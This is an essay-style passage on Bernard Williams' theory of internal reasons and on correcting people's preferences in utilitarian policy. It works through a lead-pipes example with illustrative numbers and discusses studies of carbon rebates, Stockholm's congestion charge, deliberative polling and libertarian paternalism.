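Williams also corrects people's beliefs in his theory of reasons for action. In *Internal and external reasons*, an essay in his collection *Moral Luck* (1981), he considers two interpretations of the statement that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, it is true only if the action would serve some motive the person has. On the external interpretation, it can be true whatever the person's motives are. Williams calls a person's motives, taken together, their subjective motivational set. The set includes loyalties, emotional reactions, values and long-term projects as well as simple desires, and none of them has to be selfish.

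His main example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. Williams says that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. We can say either that the man's desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on a false belief, or that he wants gin and falsely believes that drinking from the bottle will satisfy that desire. If he does drink it, we can still explain why, and he will have acted rationally relative to his false belief. But Williams wants his theory to cover what it is rational for people to do, as well as to explain what they do, so he discounts motives that rest on error.

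People can also have reasons they don't know about. If the plain bottle next to the petrol contains gin, the man has a reason to open that one, though he does not know it. For him to have such a reason, the unknown fact must bear fairly closely and immediately on what he does. Otherwise we would say only that he *would* have a reason if he knew the fact.

People can discover internal reasons by deliberating, which for Williams involves much more than finding means to ends. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would make it entertaining. Someone with two conflicting aims may find time for both, or decide which matters more. Imagination can also change what people want. A man who longs to live in the country may lose the wish when he imagines living there in winter. Williams says there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, and he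 regards this vagueness as a merit of his theory.

The notion of a rationally sound route of deliberation may be a weakness in Williams' theory of internal reasons. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* considers whether one could defeat the theory on its own terms by attacking that notion. Unless we can tell which routes are sound, we cannot tell which reasons people have. Harsanyi faces a similar problem when he asks what people would prefer if they reasoned with the greatest possible care.

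But even imaginative deliberation has to start from a motive the person already has. *Internal and external reasons* illustrates this with Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family want him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. He hates everything about military life and has no motive for joining. His family might still say there is a reason for him to join.

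Williams argues that any reason for action must be able to explain why someone acted. The family tradition cannot explain anything Owen does unless he comes to believe that it gives him a reason. A moving speech might persuade him, but the family would need him to reach the belief by deliberating correctly, and he has no motive from which such deliberation could start. Williams concludes that statements of external reasons are false, incoherent, or misleading ways of saying something else, for instance that things would be better if Owen enlisted. We can call people selfish or cruel for lacking a motive, but Williams thinks it is "bluff" to call them irrational once we admit that nothing in their motives supports the action.

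Williams accepts the surprising consequence that a person can need something yet have no internal reason to pursue it. This is true of a man who needs medicine if he has no interest in preserving his health, his indifference does not rest on a false belief, and no deliberation could bring him to care. Williams stresses that we seldom know all this to be true. When we tell such a man that he has a reason to take the medicine, we usually suspect that at some level he wants to be well.

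It follows that something can be in a person's interest without their having a reason to pursue it. If Susan could not come to want to live by deliberating, she may have no internal reason to accept help, but help would still be in her interest. Correcting a person's factual beliefs is enough to show what they have reason to do, but to show what is in Susan's interest, we may also have to look beyond her present motives.

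In *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy*, Wilson (2016) considers Williams' views on internal reasons the key to his criticism of moral theory, so an inconsistency in them would be serious. Williams' method does resemble Harsanyi's. Both philosophers remove false beliefs and ask a hypothetical question, and both may arrive at a motive that the person never forms, since the man with the petrol, for example, may never believe that the bottle contains petrol.

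But they draw different conclusions from the answer. Williams concludes that the man has no reason to drink the petrol, given what he wants, but not that he will be satisfied if somebody takes the bottle away. Harsanyi would include the man's true preference in the sum of social utility and count its satisfaction as a gain. Williams also starts from the person's own motives. This fits his lasting concern, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, that moral theorists should not alienate people from their deepest values and projects.

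His theory may still share a technical fault with other hypothetical definitions. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, discusses an objection by David Sobel, who agrees that reasons depend on people's motives but rejects Williams' version of the view. For example, a woman who enjoys detective novels only when the ending surprises her has a reason to read the latest one. But if we gave her every relevant fact before asking what she wanted, she would know who the murderer was and no longer want to read it. Williams can avoid this result if sound deliberation does not require her to know everything, but then he has to specify which facts to leave out.

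### Acceptance produced by power

Williams' remaining use of correction concerns people who accept an unequal society. In 1985, while also objecting to idealised preferences, Williams already thought it right to ask whether people accept the official justification of a hierarchy only because of the power it is meant to support. Williams (2005), in the posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, calls this the critical theory principle. People's acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count if that same power produced their acceptance. For example, if men who hold all the power bring up women to believe that men ought to rule, the women's agreement does not make male rule legitimate.

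Williams says that it is hard to decide when power has "produced" acceptance in the relevant sense. Pupils learn geometry partly because adults make them go to school, but this does not discredit geometry. In *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he therefore offers a test that people can apply to their own beliefs, which is whether they would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

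Williams describes how the disadvantaged members of a society might come to question their belief that its system is basically just. They reflect that they believe this only because members of the more powerful party taught them to. These instructors have the authority to teach it only if the system is just, so their authority cannot support the belief. Their confidence can also be explained well without assuming that the system is just, and they benefit from the system. The disadvantaged now have no reason to keep believing what they were taught. Belief in geometry survives this scrutiny, because people can learn geometrical truths in other ways, and there is no obvious reason to teach geometry unless there is a good chance that it is true.

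Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, reads Williams as asking the slightly different question of whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. The two questions can have different answers, because people whose rulers had lost the power to coerce them might keep their old belief out of habit, then drop it when they learned where it came from.

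Even when coercion discredits people's acceptance, what they accept may still be good. Williams imagines Martians who threaten to destroy the earth unless human beings agree on a certain way of life. A couple of generations later, everyone agrees. Their agreement would not show that the way of life was good. But suppose the Martians then left, without leaving behind terror, a convenient myth or an inability to reflect, and people found they could live this way stably and reflectively. It would then be a satisfactory way of life, because people could live like this, not because the Martians had forced them to.

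The principle corrects people's views quite severely. Williams holds that an arrangement can have been unjust even while everyone accepted it, and his test relies on a judgement that they may never make. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (2022) argues that this conflicts with his aim of deriving political standards from within political life, above all from the difference between ruling people and dominating them. According to the paper, the principle is instead a standard of what people could accept on reflection, which is not strictly connected with that difference. If so, Williams brought an idealised standard of his own into politics.

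But Williams used the principle only to discount an attitude, not to replace it with another. In the earlier terms, the principle is a filter. This makes it useful in the case of people under an oppressive regime who have never come to want freedom. Williams can say that their acceptance does not justify the regime without claiming that they desire freedom or would be satisfied if the regime fell.

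### Correction without satisfaction

The best defence of Williams' consistency is that he corrects people's errors to answer questions about reasons, interests and legitimacy, which are different from the question of whether a policy satisfies those people. The table applies his views on reasons and interests to four of the cases.

| What someone does | Does the person have a reason to want it? | Is it in the person's interest? | Does it give the person what they now want? |
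|---|---|---|---|
| Takes away the cyanide | Yes | Yes | He stays alive but cannot have the drink |
| Keeps Susan alive | Perhaps not | Yes, if her despair is a general incapacity that will lift | No |
| Brainwashes the convert | No | His later approval does not show it | No, though he is pleased afterwards |
| Replaces the resident's pipes | Yes, if she wants to be healthy | Yes | She gets safer water but no pool |

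We cannot infer the last column from the others. Keeping Susan alive may be plainly right even though it frustrates her strongest wish. The utilitarian administration goes wrong when it works out what people would want if they were better informed, and then counts them as having got what they wanted.

Utilitarians can respond to this defence by no longer talking about satisfaction. Mirrlees, who already meant utility to describe well-being, could say that he was maximising interests all along, and that idealised preferences are only a way of measuring them. It would then not be enough for Williams to object that people may never have those preferences, since he agrees that people can fail to see their interests. He could still say, as he and Sen did in 1982, that such a theory loses the appeal of giving people what they want. He could also demand a theory of error. Mirrlees has evidence that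 more money harms people like the man in his example, but he needs to explain why the man cannot see this.

Williams' and Harsanyi's corrections also differ in what they require. When Williams corrects someone's beliefs, he relies on a motive the person already has, such as the wish to live or to drink gin. When the person lacks the motive, as Susan does, his test requires that their outlook actually change and that an incapacity explain why it did not change sooner. Harsanyi's definition requires neither an existing motive nor a later change of outlook.

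Williams' more cautious approach leaves him with less to say about any subjects of the oppressive regime who have no motive that freedom would serve and would never come to value it. He can say that the regime has no right to rely on their acceptance. But to say that freedom is in their interest, he would need to show that their upbringing has left them with a general incapacity, without the later change of mind that his test would count as evidence.

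## When correction raises welfare, and whether errors persist

By Williams' test, a utilitarian may correct people's preferences only if this creates more utility in the long run. Whether it does so depends largely on how many people lose their errors and how soon.

### A hundred residents

Suppose a council must choose between scheme A, a swimming pool, and scheme B, new water pipes. All 100 residents wrongly think lead is harmless, and each prefers A to B with strength 4. Anyone who learns the truth comes to prefer B to A with strength 6. The numbers are illustrative, and the example relies on the usual utilitarian assumption that we can compare the strength of different people's preferences.

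A council that counts only idealised preferences chooses B, replacing the pipes, by 600 to nothing, however many residents stay mistaken, whereas one that counts only the preferences residents have on the day of the decision chooses A, building the pool, by 400 to nothing. Williams' question is about the long run, so we should count the preferences residents will have once they live with the result. If 30 of them learn the truth, B gains 30 × 6 = 180 and loses 70 × 4 = 280, so the council should build the pool. If 50 learn it, B gains 300 and loses 200, so the council should replace the pipes.

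| Residents who learn the truth | Gain from B | Loss from B | Better scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400 | A |
| 30 | 180 | 280 | A |
| 40 | 240 | 240 | Equal |
| 50 | 300 | 200 | B |
| 100 | 600 | 0 | B |

In general, let *a* be the strength of the mistaken preference, *b* the strength of the corrected one, and *p* the share of people who learn. B is better when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). Here the break-even share is 4/(4 + 6), or 40%. If learners preferred the pipes with strength 36, it would be only 4/(4 + 36), or 10%. This may be why it seems reasonable to overrule people about grave dangers even when few of them will ever be grateful.

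The same formula applies to time. Suppose the scheme lasts ten years and the strengths are yearly amounts. If every resident learns the truth after three years, each has 3 × 4 = 12 units of frustration and 7 × 6 = 42 units of satisfaction, so B is much better. If they all learn it after seven years, each has 28 units of frustration and 18 of satisfaction, so A would have been better, even though everyone ends up agreeing with the council.

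So far the pipes have benefited only the residents who come to prefer them. Suppose they also give everyone a stronger shower, which residents already want but do not expect from new pipes. If this is worth 2 to each of them, B gains another 200. With 30 learners, B now wins 380 to 280, though 70 people are still discontented because they wanted the pool. The break-even share falls to (4 − 2)/10, or 20%. If the 70 are also annoyed, and we count this as a further loss of 1 each, B still wins 380 to 350.

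We can add only wants that the original figures leave out. Learners prefer the pipes because they want to be healthy, so adding health to their gains would count it twice. But we can add it for the 70 who never learn, since they want to be healthy too. If health is worth 5 to each of them, the pipes are better for them too, by 5 − 4 = 1 each.

### Informing people first

The council could also explain the danger before deciding. Suppose 30 residents will learn the truth whatever the council does, and a successful campaign would raise the number to 70. To compare the options, we can give each resident who gets her preferred scheme a score equal to the strength of her preference, and everyone else zero, leaving out showers and health for now. If the council runs the campaign, we subtract 60 from the total for its drawbacks, including the harm from leaving the old pipes in place for longer.

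| What the council does | Total |
|---|---|
| Builds the pool without a campaign | 70 × 4 = 280 |
| Replaces the pipes without a campaign | 30 × 6 = 180 |
| Runs a successful campaign, then replaces the pipes | 70 × 6 − 60 = 360 |
| Runs a campaign that persuades nobody, then builds the pool | 280 − 60 = 220 |

Compared with building the pool, a successful campaign gains 80 and a failed one loses 60. The campaign is therefore worth trying if its chance of success is above 60/140, or about 43%. In Egonsson's example of the classical record, the daughter would never agree to train her ear, so the chance is close to zero and informing her is not a real option.

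A campaign also lets the council check its forecast. The example assumes that everyone who learns about lead will prefer the pipes, but some residents may accept the evidence and still want the pool, perhaps because they already filter their water. A council would never find this out if it acted on idealised preferences without informing anyone, or if it used a nudge, such as making the pipes the default choice on a ballot paper.

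However, this calculation can give a utilitarian who simply adds up satisfied preferences a reason to keep the residents ignorant. Suppose the council built the pool without a campaign and nobody ever learned about lead. All 100 residents would then have the scheme they preferred, for a total of 400, compared with 360 from a successful campaign. Counting their frustrated wish for good health will usually reverse this result. But where an error harms nobody, as with the man who sits on the wrong bench because he thinks Keats wrote there, the sum may give no reason to correct it.

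### Sour grapes

The share of people who learn may also depend on what the council chooses because, as Sen and Williams noted, institutions change people's preferences. For example, 50 residents might accept the evidence if the council dug up the street and they saw the corroded pipes, while nobody would if the council built the pool. The pipes win by 300 to 200 under the preferences residents would have after the pipes went in, but the pool wins by 400 to 0 under the preferences they would have after it opened.

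Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, discusses this kind of problem in "Sour grapes", his chapter in the volume that Sen and Williams edited. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. A utilitarian who looks only at the fox's preferences would see no loss in keeping him from the grapes, but the fox thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. People unintentionally adjust their wants to what seems possible, because wanting what they cannot have is painful.

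Elster distinguishes adaptation from several similar processes. Adaptation is not deliberate, unlike a Stoic's effort to train himself to want less, and it takes place within the person, unlike manipulation by others. It also changes preferences, whereas wishful thinking distorts beliefs. For example, a man who has missed a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is a false belief, or that the top job is not worth having, which is an adapted preference. Better information could correct the false belief. But a man who has adapted his preference may already have all the facts about the job, so a theorist who corrects only factual mistakes would leave that preference as it is.

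A policy can also change preferences by teaching people something. Elster takes an example from Sen about farm labourers who are reluctant to move to the city for better wages. If a labourer moves and comes to prefer the city, he may have learned what city life is like, or he may merely have got used to it. Elster suggests asking what would happen if he moved back to the country. He should still prefer the city if he has learned something, since moving back will not by itself make him forget it, but he may soon prefer the country again if he had only got used to city life.

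Elster does not treat this test as infallible. People can become irreversibly addicted without learning anything, and people who have learned something can change their minds again by learning more. But the distinction matters for correction because a utilitarian can reasonably give more weight to the preferences of people who have tried both ways of life. If people simply come to prefer wherever they live, their preferences give an official no reason to move them in either direction. Elster considers letting people experiment with different ways of life before they commit themselves. People who spent every second year of their childhood in the country would choose with more information, but he thinks they would have less substance as persons.

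Elster also offers a test for adaptation when people lose some of their options. They may stop caring about differences between options they can no longer have, but they should not completely reverse their ranking of any two options. Suppose a free man would most like to stay free, and would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once in the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being free. Losing his freedom gives him no good reason to rank it below being a guard, so Elster takes the reversal as a sign of adaptation. A prisoner who became indifferent between being free and being a prisoner, but still preferred both to being a guard, would pass the test.

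Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution. He imagines a pre-industrial society whose people want little and are fairly satisfied. Industry makes them richer, but it also makes them want much more, so they end up less satisfied. They would still not choose to go back. Suppose total satisfaction falls from 100 to 80. A utilitarian who only ranks the two societies gets no answer, because people prefer whichever one they live in. A utilitarian who compares totals must say that industrialisation was a mistake.

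Elster finds this unacceptable, because he thinks people gained autonomy when they stopped fitting their wants to their circumstances. He thinks a large gain in autonomy can outweigh a small loss of welfare, and that we shouldn't solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers. This would explain why it seems wrong to keep the residents ignorant for the sake of a total of 400. But this explanation appeals to a value other than satisfaction, so it cannot help a utilitarian pass Williams' test. Elster also admits that he can't say what makes a want autonomous, only list some ways it can fail to be. A council that justified its policy by the residents' autonomy would need a better account of autonomy.

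### Paul the artist and Paul the banker

Preferences can also change when nobody has made a mistake. The philosopher Richard Arneson identifies welfare with the satisfaction of the preferences people would have about their own lives after ideal deliberation with full information. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve argues that this account still leaves open how to judge a change of preferences, because people care about which preferences they have.

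Voorhoeve distinguishes limited from extended preferences. A person's limited preferences compare situations while their tastes and values stay the same. Their extended preferences also compare different sets of tastes and values. Two gourmets may agree about every dish, and so have the same limited preferences about food, but one would rather lose his taste for fine dining and acquire a taste for music. Voorhoeve thinks extended preferences matter a great deal. Someone committed to a friend or a cause usually wants to go on caring about them, and would not be happy to swap this concern for one easier to satisfy.

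Voorhoeve's main example is Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school, come to share the values of bankers and succeed as a banker. Voorhoeve measures Paul's preferences on a scale from 0, the worst outcome by Paul's present values, to 1, the best. Paul gives his present life 0.8, which means he would be equally willing to keep it or take a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. He gives life as a successful banker with a banker's values only 0.3, but if he became that banker, he would give the same life 1.

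Business school raises Paul's welfare from 0.8 to 1 if we judge each life by the preferences he would have while living it, but lowers it from 0.8 to 0.3 if we judge both lives by his present preferences. Voorhoeve rejects the first method because it ignores Paul's present interest in remaining someone who cares about art. The second is no better, because it judges the banker by values he no longer holds. The first method also assumes that a score of 1 on the banker's scale is worth more to Paul than 0.8 on the artist's, although each scale measures lives only against the best and worst lives by its own standards.

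Averaging the two sets of preferences doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Paul has been an artist for thirty years and a banker for ten. If we weight his preferences by how long he has held them, evening classes in art appreciation may count as improving his welfare even though he now sees no value in them. Voorhoeve suggests that a public standard of welfare should instead list goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure and success in one's main endeavours. The list would include conditions that help people keep or develop the values they want to have.

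This problem is less serious in the lead pipes case than in Paul's. Most residents would want to know if their water was harming them, so they would approve in advance of how the evidence would change their preferences. The problem is more serious for the villager who wants an old burial ground left alone. If the council builds a car park on it, she may eventually find the car park convenient and stop thinking about the dead. The prospect of that change would appal her now. Voorhoeve excludes changes caused by coercion or by damage to people's thinking, as Williams excluded the brainwashed convert's approval. But the villager might change simply because years had passed.

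### Rebates that people did not notice

Nobody can directly observe a whole population's idealised preferences, but researchers can find out what people believe about a policy, whether a particular fact changes their minds, and whether the change lasts. From this they can learn fairly directly whether people's errors persist, but only indirectly what people would want if informed.

In 2019 the Canadian government introduced a carbon tax in provinces that lacked an adequate carbon price, and returned the revenue to households as a rebate. About 80% of households received more in rebates than they paid in tax. Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) studied what people knew about this policy and a similar one in Switzerland. They began with 3,313 people in five Canadian provinces and surveyed them five times between February 2019 and May 2020. By the last survey, 899 remained.

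Just after the first rebates, only 55% of respondents in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan correctly believed they had received one. On average, people in Ontario thought their household had received $149, when the true average was $217. In Saskatchewan, they thought it was $268, when the true average was $444. Support for carbon pricing changed little over the whole period, ending within two percentage points of its starting level in Ontario and rising five points to 32% in Saskatchewan.

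To test whether better information would make a difference, the researchers then showed a random half of 605 respondents in the two provinces a copy of their own tax return with the correct rebate displayed prominently. These people raised their estimates of the rebate but did not become more supportive of the tax. They also became more likely to think that they paid more than they got back, a change concentrated among Conservative voters. Correcting one error apparently made a related one worse, perhaps because some people had never thought about whether the rebate covered their costs and found the true figure disappointingly small.

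Switzerland had been returning carbon tax revenue to its residents for over ten years when researchers surveyed 1,050 of them in December 2019. Each resident received 5.35 francs a month as a discount on their health insurance bill. Only 12% knew that the revenue went back to the public, and 85% did not know about the discount. The researchers asked half the respondents to fetch their insurance form, then showed them a sample form with the discount highlighted. This raised support for the existing tax by about 0.19 points on a four-point scale, but had no clear effect on support for a higher tax.

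The Swiss results show that people can remain ignorant of a benefit for years, even when the government tells them about it on an annual form. That supports Williams' premise that errors may persist. But people have little reason to investigate a benefit of five francs a month. They might pay much more attention to a warning that their tap water was poisoning their children.

Neither experiment shows what fully informed people would want. The researchers told people about the tax's benefits but not its costs, and someone can understand both and still oppose it on principle. The Canadian results do show that guessing is risky. Telling voters who opposed the tax how much money they received did not lead them to support it, although an official might have assumed it would.

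From 2022 Canada paid the rebates directly to households four times a year instead of through the annual tax return, which made them easier to notice. In 2025 the Liberal Party, which had introduced the tax, set the consumer charge to zero from 1 April under a new prime minister, Mark Carney, and the last rebates went out that month. We can't conclude that ignorance of the rebate ended the tax, because opponents also objected to fuel prices and to the policy itself. But its end illustrates a problem for a council that expects people to learn slowly. If the residents would accept the evidence after three years but voters reverse the policy just before then, the council has caused nearly three years of frustration and none of the later satisfaction.

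### How Stockholm came to accept its congestion charge

Stockholm is a more encouraging example for governments that expect people to accept policies they first opposed. In January 2006 the city began charging drivers to cross a line around its centre, despite public opposition and the mayor's earlier promise not to do so. Traffic across the line fell by about 22%. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. Support here means the share who would vote yes, excluding those who did not know.

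| Survey | Situation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Before the trial | 43% |
| 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | During the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | After the charge became permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge in force | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge in force | 68% |

Eliasson finds little evidence that support rose because people saw the charge's benefits and realised they had been wrong. People who believed that the charge reduced congestion were always more likely to support it, but the number who believed this did not change nearly enough to explain the rise. By 2010 and 2011, belief in the benefits had fallen back to about its 2004 level, while support remained high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who often paid, it rose from 15% to 53%.

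Eliasson considers several other explanations. People may dislike any change, so that they first resist a charge and then its removal. Politicians also stopped arguing about the charge in moral terms and began to treat it as a practical way to reduce congestion and raise money. Some people may have had good reasons to change their minds that had nothing to do with traffic. The charge began with a broken promise, but a majority later approved it in a referendum, and the government agreed to spend the revenue on a new road. Someone who had objected to the broken promise could reasonably drop that objection without having been mistaken.

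Many people did not notice how much their travel and opinions had changed. Eliasson estimates that travellers were unaware of about three quarters of the reduction in their car trips. In the 2006 survey, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year. In 2007, only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006. People who approve of a policy afterwards may therefore be unable to say reliably whether they learned something or got used to it.

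Stockholm also offers a rough version of Elster's test, because the city switched the charge off for some weeks before the referendum in September 2006. About 53% voted to keep it, about the same as support during the trial. If people had merely got used to paying, we might expect their support to fade once they no longer had to. But a few weeks is a short time to lose a habit, and voters knew the charge might return. The surveys also questioned different people each time and did not all cover the same area, so they cannot show how any particular person changed.

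A later study in Gothenburg, which introduced a similar charge in 2013, separated the possible causes more carefully. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, surveyed residents by post before and after the charge began. They concluded that attitudes changed mainly because of status quo bias, a tendency to favour whatever arrangement is already in place, and not at all because the benefits were larger than people had expected. Support does not necessarily keep rising. According to *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, it declined slightly in the two cities after they revised their systems.

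The people in Williams' example stay discontented because they keep their errors, but some people in Stockholm stopped objecting to the charge while still wrongly believing that it had no effect on traffic. The calculation about the hundred residents gives the same result whether people learn about lead or just get used to the pipes, because a preference of strength 6 adds 6 in either case. This makes correction easier to justify by Williams' test, but it also means officials could justify almost any policy that people eventually get used to. Eliasson finds it troubling that a planner might overrule the public on the grounds that people will support the policy afterwards.

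Approval from people who have got used to a policy is also weaker evidence that it served their idealised preferences. If they would equally have got used to having no charge, we can infer little from their approval about which arrangement they would choose with full information. Their approval still shows that they no longer feel frustrated, which matters to anyone who counts actual preferences.

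### Whether informed preferences last

If the council informed only a sample of residents to see what they would choose, it would need to know whether their new preferences would last. Political scientists have studied this with random samples of citizens. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports on America in One Room, a national experiment that brought 523 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They received briefing materials with arguments on both sides of each proposal, discussed five policy areas in groups of about 13, and questioned experts. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same surveys but did not attend.

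Many participants changed their minds. Republicans and Democrats moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals on which they had been extremely polarised. On some proposals the average view in one party shifted by 40 percentage points. The control group hardly changed. The researchers also combined the answers into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), and asked the same questions again about ten months later.

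| Area of policy | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

On immigration, participants had moved 1.17 points to the left by the end of the weekend, but only about 0.3 of this remained ten months later. On the economy, they had moved about half a point to the right, and nearly all of that disappeared. Fishkin and colleagues find that the long-term effects on policy opinions seem to disappear when participants are compared with the control group. But a year after the event, participants differed significantly from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement.

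The preferences people had at the end of the weekend are probably closer to informed preferences than those in ordinary opinion polls. But they are not idealised preferences in Harsanyi's sense, because nobody can learn all the relevant facts about five areas of policy in a few days. We also can't tell whether people later went back to their old mistakes. They returned to a bitter election campaign and their usual sources of news, but they may also have learned new facts or found better arguments for their original views.

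Fishkin and colleagues do not think this reversion defeats the main purpose of such events. A government wants to know what the public would think after careful discussion, and it can ask the participants while they still remember the arguments. That is a sensible way to get advice, but it strengthens Williams' objection, because a government that followed the advice might ten months later be satisfying a preference that most of the public never had and many of the participants no longer held.

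People can believe that lead is poisonous without weighing many arguments against each other, so that belief may be harder to lose than opinions about immigration or taxes. But the council should not assume that residents will stay persuaded. Suppose a campaign convinced all 100 residents, but they went back to their old view after one year of a ten-year scheme. Each would get 6 units of satisfaction in the first year and 9 × 4 = 36 units of frustration over the other nine, so the pool would have been better unless the pipes also served other things that residents wanted. The council would have to keep them persuaded for at least four of the ten years to reach the break-even share of 40%.

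## Corrected preferences in economics, and the right to act on them

A council that cannot keep residents persuaded could instead arrange their choices so that they end up with what they would want if informed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the behavioural economist Richard Thaler proposed this as a general approach to policy in 2003, and popularised it in their book *Nudge* (2008). Their work applied idealised preferences, an idea from moral philosophy, to decisions about pensions and canteen food. It also gave practical importance to a question Williams raised and left open, how far anyone has the right to act on a correction that the people concerned do not accept.

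### Mistakes as market failures

Under the usual assumptions of economic theory, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Where those assumptions fail, as with monopolies and pollution, economists speak of market failure and see a case for the government to step in. Qizilbash (2021), in *Informed preference consequentialism, contractarianism and libertarian paternalism*, points out that this defence of markets uses people's actual preferences to measure how well off they are.

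Suppose a man pays £20 for a tonic that he wrongly thinks will cure his back pain. He and the seller both prefer the trade to no trade, so both gain by their actual preferences. But by his idealised preferences he has wasted £20, however competitive the market is. Sunstein calls failures that arise from the human tendency to err behavioural market failures. Qizilbash traces the reasoning to Harsanyi, since anyone who identifies welfare with true preferences must count the purchase as a loss.

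But the tonic differs from pollution in a way that matters to Williams' objection, because the man who believes in it wants to go on buying it. He may resent a ban for as long as his back hurts, whereas a factory's neighbours know that they dislike the smoke and will be glad when the government stops it.

### Setting the default

Sunstein and Thaler argue that people often make decisions they would not make if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. To help them, Sunstein and Thaler propose what they call libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because officials and employers try to improve people's welfare by influencing their choices, and libertarian because they leave every option open.

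Suppose, for example, that a firm runs a pension scheme that new employees can join by signing a form. Many of them mean to sign it but never do. The firm then changes the default and enrols everyone except those who sign a form to opt out. The pension and the contributions are the same as before, but more people save.

Sunstein and Thaler argue that this sort of influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria director has to put some food at eye level, and customers choose more of whatever she puts there. They think it makes no sense for her to try to give customers what they would choose on their own if customers have no firm preferences until they see the counter. Qizilbash replies that this shows only that someone must arrange the food. A director who puts the most profitable cakes at the front influences her customers, but she is not a paternalist, because she is not trying to benefit them.

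The stated aim is to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". "Themselves" could refer to the employee on her first day at work, the same woman when she retires, or the woman she would be with unlimited cognitive abilities. Sunstein and Thaler's benchmark suggests the last. Since nobody has unlimited cognitive abilities, no employee can ever make that judgement, and the aim again depends on a preference that nobody holds.

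In practice, a default often avoids the problem. Suppose that of every 100 new employees, 60 want to save but would never get round to signing the old form. Another 30 do not want to save and opt out. The remaining 10 do not want to save either, but they ignore the letter about the scheme and later run short of money for the rent. Under the new default, the first two groups get what they already wanted. Only the last 10 resemble the discontented people in Williams' example, and they can leave once they notice.

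Defaults therefore work best for people who have the right preference but fail to act on it. They help less with people who lack that preference, because those who feel strongly will opt out and act on their mistaken one. A council also cannot use a default where everyone must have the same thing, since it cannot, for example, replace the water main under a street for some households and keep the old one for their neighbours.

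### Taking away the bias

To choose a default well, a planner has to know what people would prefer if they made no mistakes. Many behavioural economists try to infer this from people's choices, a method that the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, when someone's choices break the rules of rational choice, the economist treats some of them as mistakes. The economist then reconstructs the preferences the person would have acted on if no psychological mechanism had distorted their reasoning, and measures welfare by those preferences.

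We can write this as a sum. Let U(x, f) be the value that a person's choices reveal for an option x when someone presents it in a particular way, or frame, f. Let V(x) be its true value to the person, which does not depend on the frame, and let b(x, f) be the bias the frame produces. Then

U(x, f) = V(x) + b(x, f),

and the economist has to subtract the bias to find the true value.

But we observe only U. Infante and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on coffee mugs by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler. They asked some students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. They gave other students a mug and asked what price they would sell it back for. Either way, a student went home with a mug or with money. Yet the median student valued the mug at $3.12 when choosing and at $7.12 when selling, probably because losing a mug feels worse than failing to gain one. Suppose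 a single student would give both answers. Here are three of the many ways to divide those answers into true value and bias.

| Assumed true value | Bias when choosing | Bias when selling |
|---|---|---|
| $3.12 | 0 | +$4.00 |
| $5.00 | −$1.88 | +$2.12 |
| $7.12 | −$4.00 | 0 |

Each row fits the observations perfectly. We know why the answers differ, but we can't tell from the observations which is correct, or whether either is. Whitman and Rizzo (2015) conclude more generally, in *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism*, that even if it is irrational to have inconsistent preferences, a paternalist is not thereby entitled to pick one of them and call it the person's true preference.

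When people's choices vary with circumstances, a planner may be tempted to treat the choice she approves of as their true preference. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy when they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same. These choices do not show that the workers truly prefer apples to chocolate bars, even if a planner feels sure that they do. If her reason is that apples are healthier, she is relying on her own view of what is good for them.

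Some mistakes are much easier to identify. Infante and colleagues accept that if several companies supply the same electricity, a customer who misreads a complicated tariff and pays more has made a mistake, since we can safely assume that customers want to pay less. The resident who wants to be healthy and thinks lead is harmless has made a similar mistake. The economist can correct it without any special method, because it concerns the means to something the resident already wants.

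### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues also object that preference purification seems to depend on the idea that each of us contains an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that keeps the agent from acting on them. Behavioural economists describe the psychology of the shell in detail, including inattention and the fear of loss, but they have no psychology of the inner agent and simply assume that it is rational. Infante and colleagues see no general reason to believe that such agents exist.

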